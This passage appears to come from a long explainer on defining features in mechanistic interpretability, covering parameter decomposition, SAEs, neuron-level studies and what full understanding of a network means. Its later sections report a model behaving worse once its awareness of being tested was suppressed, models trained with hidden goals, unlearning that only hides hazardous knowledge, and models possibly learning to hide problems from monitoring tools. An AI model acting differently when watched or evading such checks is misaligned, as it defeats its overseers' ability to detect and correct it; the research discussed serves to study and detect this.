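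W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + … + Δ

Each subcomponent reads one direction and writes another. For an activation x, subcomponent 1 computes the dot product v₁ · x and adds u₁ times the result to the output. Δ is whatever the subcomponents leave out, and training keeps it small. Subcomponents from several matrices can form a full component, but Bushnaq and colleagues could usually interpret individual subcomponents without grouping them.

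A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each position in a text. The scale runs from 0, for a subcomponent that can be removed without changing the model's output, to 1, for one that is needed to keep the output the same. Training pushes these values down so that few subcomponents matter at a time. It also penalises subcomponents that matter on many inputs, to make it less likely that one subcomponent combines unrelated computations.

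Training then tests these estimates by removing the supposedly unimportant subcomponents, wholly or partly, in many combinations, and penalising any change in the output. Some combinations are random, and others are found by searching for the most damaging one. Removing them all at once would be too weak a test, because if two subcomponents push the output in opposite directions, removing both may leave it unchanged even though removing either one alone would change it.

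The test also discourages the splitting that affects SAEs. Suppose a network has a mechanism that acts on the seven weekdays, represented as evenly spaced points on a circle. Seven subcomponents, each giving the right output for its own day, would fail the test even if only one were counted as important at a time. The other six must be harmless when left in place, but each also responds to other days, so the output with all seven is 3.5 times too large. Two subcomponents, one for each axis of the plane, avoid this problem, although most days then need both.

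When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. They compared this with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to imitate what a layer does. The number of transcoder latents in use grew roughly in line with dictionary size.

The main decomposition had 38,912 subcomponents. Just under 10,000 were in use by a looser criterion, and on average 205 mattered at any one position. One subcomponent responds to the word "it". A pair of others makes the model attend to recent tokens and works across several attention heads, so studying one head at a time would show only part of the mechanism.

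The decomposition is still approximate. With only the important subcomponents in place, the model predicted text about as well as it had after 8% to 12% of its training. For comparison, when other researchers replaced the activations at a single layer of GPT-4 with an SAE's reconstructions, its performance fell to that of a model trained with 10% of the compute. After 20 steps, the search for damaging combinations found ones that changed the model's predictions moderately, and after 160 steps it found ones that changed them beyond recognition. But Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness would be desirable. A participant in an online discussion of the paper added that the method would not easily separate circuits that are all active on every token.

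The method also doesn't remove the choice that Chan describes, because someone still has to decide what counts as simple. Bushnaq and colleagues are not confident that their measure of simplicity is the best one. They note that calling the components a network's true mechanisms assumes that such mechanisms exist outside toy models.

### The return to neurons

The decomposition gave some unexpected support for treating neurons as units of computation. The model has 12,288 neurons, which is more than the number of subcomponents in use, even counting those in the attention layers. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, gives the small number of subcomponents in the neuron layers as one reason to expect superposition in the residual stream but not among neurons. Superposition everywhere would also cause too much interference, and compression is more necessary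 in the residual stream, which has 768 dimensions in this model, while each layer has 3,072 neurons. The count is not conclusive, because Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some subcomponents combined two unrelated computations.

Neurons are already part of the network, so using them as units avoids having to train a second network and introduces no reconstruction error. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a small number of neurons could account for a behaviour. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentence beginnings such as "The parents" and measured how much higher it scored "are" than "is". To test a set of neurons, they fixed all the others at their average activations and checked whether the difference remained. They also did the reverse, fixing only the chosen neurons and checking whether the difference disappeared.

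About 100 neurons were enough to control the behaviour, and about 200 passed both tests almost perfectly. SAE latents did no better for the same number of units. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because researchers had measured the layer's output after the next set of weights had combined the neurons' activations. Circuits built from individual neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the coordinates of that output. A better method of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap between neurons and SAEs. The result shows that few neurons matter for this task, but any of them could have unrelated functions in other texts.

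*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) makes the broader claim that most neurons have one main job. In many current models, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts the two signs, or poles, separately. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. By contrast, the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

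The 90% figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as one job, and Cammarata warns against treating it as precise. A neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative counts as two clean poles, so the share of neurons with a single job could be lower.

Cammarata also withdraws some of the original evidence for superposition. In 2019, Cammarata and Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next layer. They concluded that the network was storing the car among the dog neurons for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the required structure. Researchers had also found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, but with an improved architecture and the same size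 and training data, 99% to 100% of the layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

Cammarata says that most of the remaining apparent mixtures come from neurons that extend what they already detect. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well call it polysemantic.

### Judging neurons by what they do

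In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model has many groups of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. When the researchers removed the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. To find what each neuron did, they traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used its output, then grouped its activations by these connections. Most neurons had one group, or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, one neuron was used mainly for Colorado and rarely for tornadoes.

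They then tested written descriptions of the neurons. Given a description, a language model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In another test, activations simulated from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. Language models could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. The simulation result is more informative than the 95% accuracy, because random text is an easy comparison and a description could pass that test without capturing the neuron's exact role. The simulation result covers only strong activations, but Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when strongly active.

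A neuron that looks polysemantic because it responds to unrelated inputs may still have the same effect on the output each time. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John". It does so both when the expected name is that of the author of the fourth Gospel and when it is John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. An automated description of the inputs that activate the neuron does not mention John.

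Each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, so its contribution always lies along one line. Whether that contribution has a readable meaning is an empirical question. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This doesn't show that each neuron has only one meaning, because a neuron could contribute different concepts in different contexts. For this reason, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) still describes neurons as polysemantic.

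Turner and colleagues point to another difficulty that would remain even with a perfect set of units. Layers communicate through a residual stream with limited capacity, so a large weight can connect two units that are never active together on real text. Researchers would need to know which connections the model uses, as well as what its units mean, to avoid mistaking such a weight for part of the computation.

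### More neurons in larger models

The 2.9% result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters and measured how many neurons each had to keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In all four families of dense models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew much faster than the share fell, so larger models needed more neurons per token.

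| Model family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These numbers show that a falling share of active neurons does not make a model's predictions simpler to describe. They are consistent with Arora and colleagues' circuits of 100 neurons, which explain a preference between two verb forms while everything else stays at its average. Each of the 286,000 neurons could still have a clear role.

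Part of the apparent neatness may also come from the mixture-of-experts design. In two such models, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. This may not apply to the model Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. However, they left an expert that is always on out of their measurement. Including it raises the share of active neurons kept from about 8% to 18% under their rule, or to 12% if one ranks all the neurons together and keeps only those needed to reach the same loss.

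testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that the results also depend on which texts the researchers used. The post proposes testing the descriptions on gibberish, on patterns the model must learn from the prompt, and on prompts designed to get around its safeguards. Such tests would help to show whether a description captures a neuron's job or only its usual inputs.

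### Larger networks and finer neurons

Elhage and colleagues propose that a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Cammarata's work on vision models partly supports this. Across a 300-fold range of network sizes, Cammarata found neurons with clear functions and no sign that small networks combine unrelated things. But the functions changed with size. A small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for specific kinds.

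If a property counts as a feature when a network of some size dedicates a neuron to it, then "car" and the specific kinds of car all qualify. If every network above a certain size must dedicate a neuron to the property, "car" qualifies only if larger networks keep a general car neuron alongside the specific ones. The specific kinds could likewise lose their neurons as networks grow further. The definition assumes that the set of features stops changing at some size, and these results give no reason to expect that.

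Latents split in a similar way when an SAE's dictionary grows, but the sparsity penalty may cause that, whereas here the networks themselves divide the concepts more finely. The improved versions of InceptionV1 also suggest that network size was not the main obstacle to finding clear neurons, since they became interpretable without getting larger.

Defining features as units of computation avoids the need for an ideal network, but it ties each feature to a particular network. For example, a small network that handles all cars alike has a car feature, but a larger network that handles taxis and sports cars separately may not have one, even if both networks recognise every car they see.

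## What would fully understanding a network mean under each definition?

Ambitious interpretability aims to understand all or most of how a network works, rather than only enough for one task. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025) describes the goal as full understanding, but admits that the field has no watertight definition of it. What would count as success depends on how researchers define a feature.

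### Detecting and changing the concepts that matter

If features are concepts, researchers can stop once they can reliably detect and change the ones they care about, such as deception, even without a complete list. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind in July 2025, describes a similar goal of detecting 90% of the concepts a model is using, 90% of the time, and relying on other techniques for the rest.

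Reliable detection has two parts, which Anthropic researchers call specificity and sensitivity. Specificity is the chance that the concept is present when the detector is active, and sensitivity is the chance that the detector is active when the concept is present. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 passages are in Arabic, and that a latent is active on 60 passages, 57 of them Arabic. Its specificity is 95%, but its sensitivity is 57%. Someone who read only the passages that activate the latent would think it an excellent Arabic detector, because they wouldn't see the 43 Arabic passages it missed.

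Sensitivity is harder to measure because researchers have to find the concept in ordinary text. The Anthropic team had Claude rate how relevant a concept was to each of 160,000 short passages, then checked how often the matching latent was active on the relevant ones. The latents did not fit their loose labels perfectly, and there was some evidence that several latents together covered a broad topic.

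This goal also lets researchers compare features with simpler tools. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found in *AXBENCH* that even simple baselines outperformed SAEs at steering (changing a model's behaviour in a chosen way). Nanda (2025) reports in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that SAEs are good at suggesting unexpected explanations. When researchers already know the concept, SAEs do worse than probes and steering vectors (directions added to a model's activations).

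In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap tested whether single neurons could do these jobs without extra training or labelled examples. They chose neurons by the text that activated them and by what they contributed to the output. As detectors of harmful text, the neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods. Neurons are therefore most attractive as detectors when there are no labelled examples of the concept.

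The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that fine-tuning had added to models. Shone and Dunlap tested "unlearning" methods, which are supposed to remove hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks, and found that most appeared to hide the knowledge instead. A developer who checked only the model's answers could wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone.

### A complete dictionary

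If features are directions, fully understanding a network requires a complete dictionary of them. Elhage and colleagues hoped such a dictionary would help show that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people. Testing can't show this because no one can try every input, but researchers could check every feature if they had a complete list.

They did not expect a safe model to lack features for deception. A model needs to represent deception to follow the plot of a crime novel, for example. It would be more useful to show that these features play no part in particular circuits, such as those that determine what the model tells its users. Researchers could not show this with an incomplete dictionary, because a deception feature missing from it might play a part in those circuits.

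Chris Olah argued in Anthropic's July 2024 update that existing dictionaries were far from complete. Some of the 13 million features in one SAE represented San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude could also provide information about small coffee shops and street intersections. Olah estimated that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, which suggested at least a hundred times as many features, or more than a billion. He compared these rare features to dark matter because researchers might see their effects but be unable to observe them directly. Unless SAEs become far more efficient, features rarer than some threshold may be impossible to find.

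The estimate assumes that a model has a separate feature for each coffee shop, but it could instead combine features for the street, the type of business and so on. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, which generally represent concepts related to the fact. A model may therefore need far fewer features than it knows facts. But a list of features would then leave out the facts themselves, which depend on how the features combine.

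Reconstruction error gives more direct evidence that a dictionary is incomplete. In 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations. Replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstructions lowered GPT-4's performance to that of a model trained with 10% of the compute, so the SAE had left out something the model used. Nanda and colleagues wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that the error in such dictionaries "shows no signs of going away".

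They also found the measure hard to interpret. A perfect reconstruction would be very valuable, but it is unclear what researchers could do with one that merely had a smaller error. A small error also would not make a dictionary safe to rely on. Suppose a dictionary lacks a feature that is active on one token in 10 million, and the omission raises the model's loss on that token by 5. The average loss would rise by only 0.0000005, which no one would notice, even if the feature controls a dangerous behaviour.

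If neurons are the units, the list of units is complete from the start. But researchers still have to describe every neuron well enough to rule out a dangerous role, including one it plays only rarely.

Even a perfect dictionary of features would fully explain a network only if everything important about the network corresponded to a feature. Lewis Smith questions this assumption in *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. Smith accepts that networks represent many things as directions, but considers this weak evidence for the strong feature hypothesis, that all of a network's mechanisms can be explained as operations on directions that each have a specific function.

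One of Smith's objections draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of a chess program that tends to bring its queen out early. You can predict its moves by assuming that it wants its queen out early, but no line of code or stored value represents that preference. The preference results from how the program searches through possible moves. If a language model's tendency to deceive arose in a similar way, researchers could inspect every feature without finding it. Smith also points out a regress. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, something must still explain how the feature comes to have that meaning. Smith thinks the explanation has to come from what the network does with the feature.

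In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that "is wrong" would have made a better title than "could be wrong". Smith thought it more defensible to claim only that networks work mainly with atomic directions, whether or not people can interpret them. Smith remains sceptical of this narrower claim, though the directions that Peng and colleagues found across SAEs of different sizes are some evidence for it.

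### Reproducing and predicting the network

If features are units of computation, full understanding means having a description of the units that reproduces what the network does and predicts what it will do on new inputs. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. Predicting behaviour on arbitrary inputs is close to full understanding in this sense, but one can achieve some practical goals with much less knowledge, for example by finding a single mechanism and switching it off.

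A description can predict all of a network's outputs and still be wrong about how the network computes them. The small network that learned modular addition gives the same answers as a person who adds and carries, but it uses Fourier transforms. Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi therefore argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that a faithful explanation must match the network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs.

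Gao proposes two ways to measure progress. In the first, researchers write an explanation of when each feature is active, use the explanation to simulate its activations, and run the network on the simulated activations. If the explanations are good, the network should perform as well as before. The second is causal scrubbing, in which researchers swap activations between inputs that their explanation treats as equivalent and check whether the behaviour stays the same. Gao writes that every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures, so researchers have to use weaker ones.

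Tigges and colleagues ran a weaker version of the first test, simulating one neuron while the rest of the network ran normally. Simulating every neuron at once would be much harder, because errors in early layers would change the inputs to later ones.

Researchers have come closer to the goal in small or specially trained networks. In 2022, a well-known explanation of one simple language-model behaviour involved more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and did not cover the neurons. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but in new networks trained to have sparse connections rather than in existing ones. Even in these networks, neurons picked at random are much harder to interpret than those in the circuits the team isolated. Cammarata describes an improved version of InceptionV1, an image classifier, as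 the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands.

Another test is whether researchers can predict the model's behaviour on new inputs. As a minimum standard, testingthewaters suggests that an explanation should help them predict it better than they could by just reading the prompt.

One reader of Gao's essay doubts that full understanding is possible, since no person can hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Looking up only the details relevant to one question doesn't solve this, because a perfect answer also requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the network would change it. Networks also often compensate when researchers remove a part, which makes it hard to learn what the part did. Gao accepts that the goal may be impossible but thinks the potential benefit justifies the attempt.

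### Is a settled definition necessary?

Olah noted in 2024 that theories can be useful even if they turn out to be wrong. Tom Henighan of Anthropic makes the same point with caloric, an invisible fluid that scientists once thought was heat. Caloric does not exist, but Sadi Carnot used the theory to work out the limits on the efficiency of steam engines. Features could likewise prove useful even if they don't exist. Smith partly agrees, and considers SAEs useful for exploring a model as long as researchers don't assume the latents are the model's true variables.

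Nanda and colleagues think researchers can do useful work without settling the definition of a feature or fully understanding a network. Complete reverse engineering is no longer the main goal of their team at Google DeepMind. The team now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress with proxy tasks, which are tests on current models that stand in for the real goal.

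Nanda and colleagues' main example is Anthropic's safety testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model behaved badly in 0% of the existing tests, but it had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate of bad behaviour rose to about 8%. They made the vector by comparing the model's activations on a single pair of prompts, and SAEs did no better. The vector's usefulness depended on whether it affected only the model's awareness of being tested, not on whether it was one of Claude's features. Nanda and colleagues warn that side effects are hard to rule out.

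Proxy tasks can also test understanding. In one study, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues who did not know the goal tried to discover it. Nanda and colleagues want the field to judge ambitious work by results on such tasks instead of by reconstruction error.

Gao compares the pragmatic approach to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. A debugger shows what the whole program is doing and can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also argues that researchers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of predicting when it will stop working, which matters because future models may be very different. A reader adds that if developers train a model against a warning signal, the model may learn to hide the problem from the tool that produces the signal. The reader expects a deeper understanding to be harder to evade.

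Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved towards near-term work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team used to focus mainly on decomposing networks to understand them fully, but over the past year has turned to research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output reveals less. Another is the need to explain recent incidents in which models misbehaved. These reasons concern urgency and don't show that full understanding is unachievable.

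Chan's suggestion of testing a system one class of input at a time is a compromise. Researchers can do this without knowing which units the network uses, but it does not cover new kinds of input. A mathematician who commented on Gao's essay asked whether a network might have a good explanation for every small region of its data but no single explanation for all of it. If so, working case by case might be the best anyone could do.

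How much the definition matters depends on the claim. Researchers can steer a model with any direction that has the right effect, but to claim that a model has no dangerous features, they have to say what would count as one and how they know their list is complete.

### Claiming to have found a feature

"We found the model's Arabic feature" could be a claim about a concept, a direction or a unit of computation, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

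| Claim | What to state | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Something in the network represents Arabic text | What counts as Arabic text, and how active the detector must be | Specificity and sensitivity, including on text that mentions Arab countries in other languages; the effect of changing the activation |
| Arabic is one of the basic directions at this layer | The method, dictionary size, training data and random seed | Whether the direction reappears when these change, and whether the same method gives similar results on a random network |
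| The network computes with this unit | Which parts of the network set its value and which use it | The effect of removing it alone and together with other units; predictions for new kinds of input |

A description of what activates a latent does not show what the latent does. In May 2026, Anthropic researchers reported that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behaviour, so researchers should examine those connections too. Anyone who claims that a feature is useful should compare it with a probe, a steering vector or a change to the prompt. Researchers should also write down what they expect before each experiment, since almost any result is easy to explain afterwards.

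If the evidence covers only one SAE, a more accurate report would be: "This latent was active on 57% of the Arabic passages in our sample, and increasing it made the model more likely to answer in Arabic." That is enough for someone who wants to steer the model, but it does not show whether the model has other representations of Arabic or whether it uses this one when no one is intervening.
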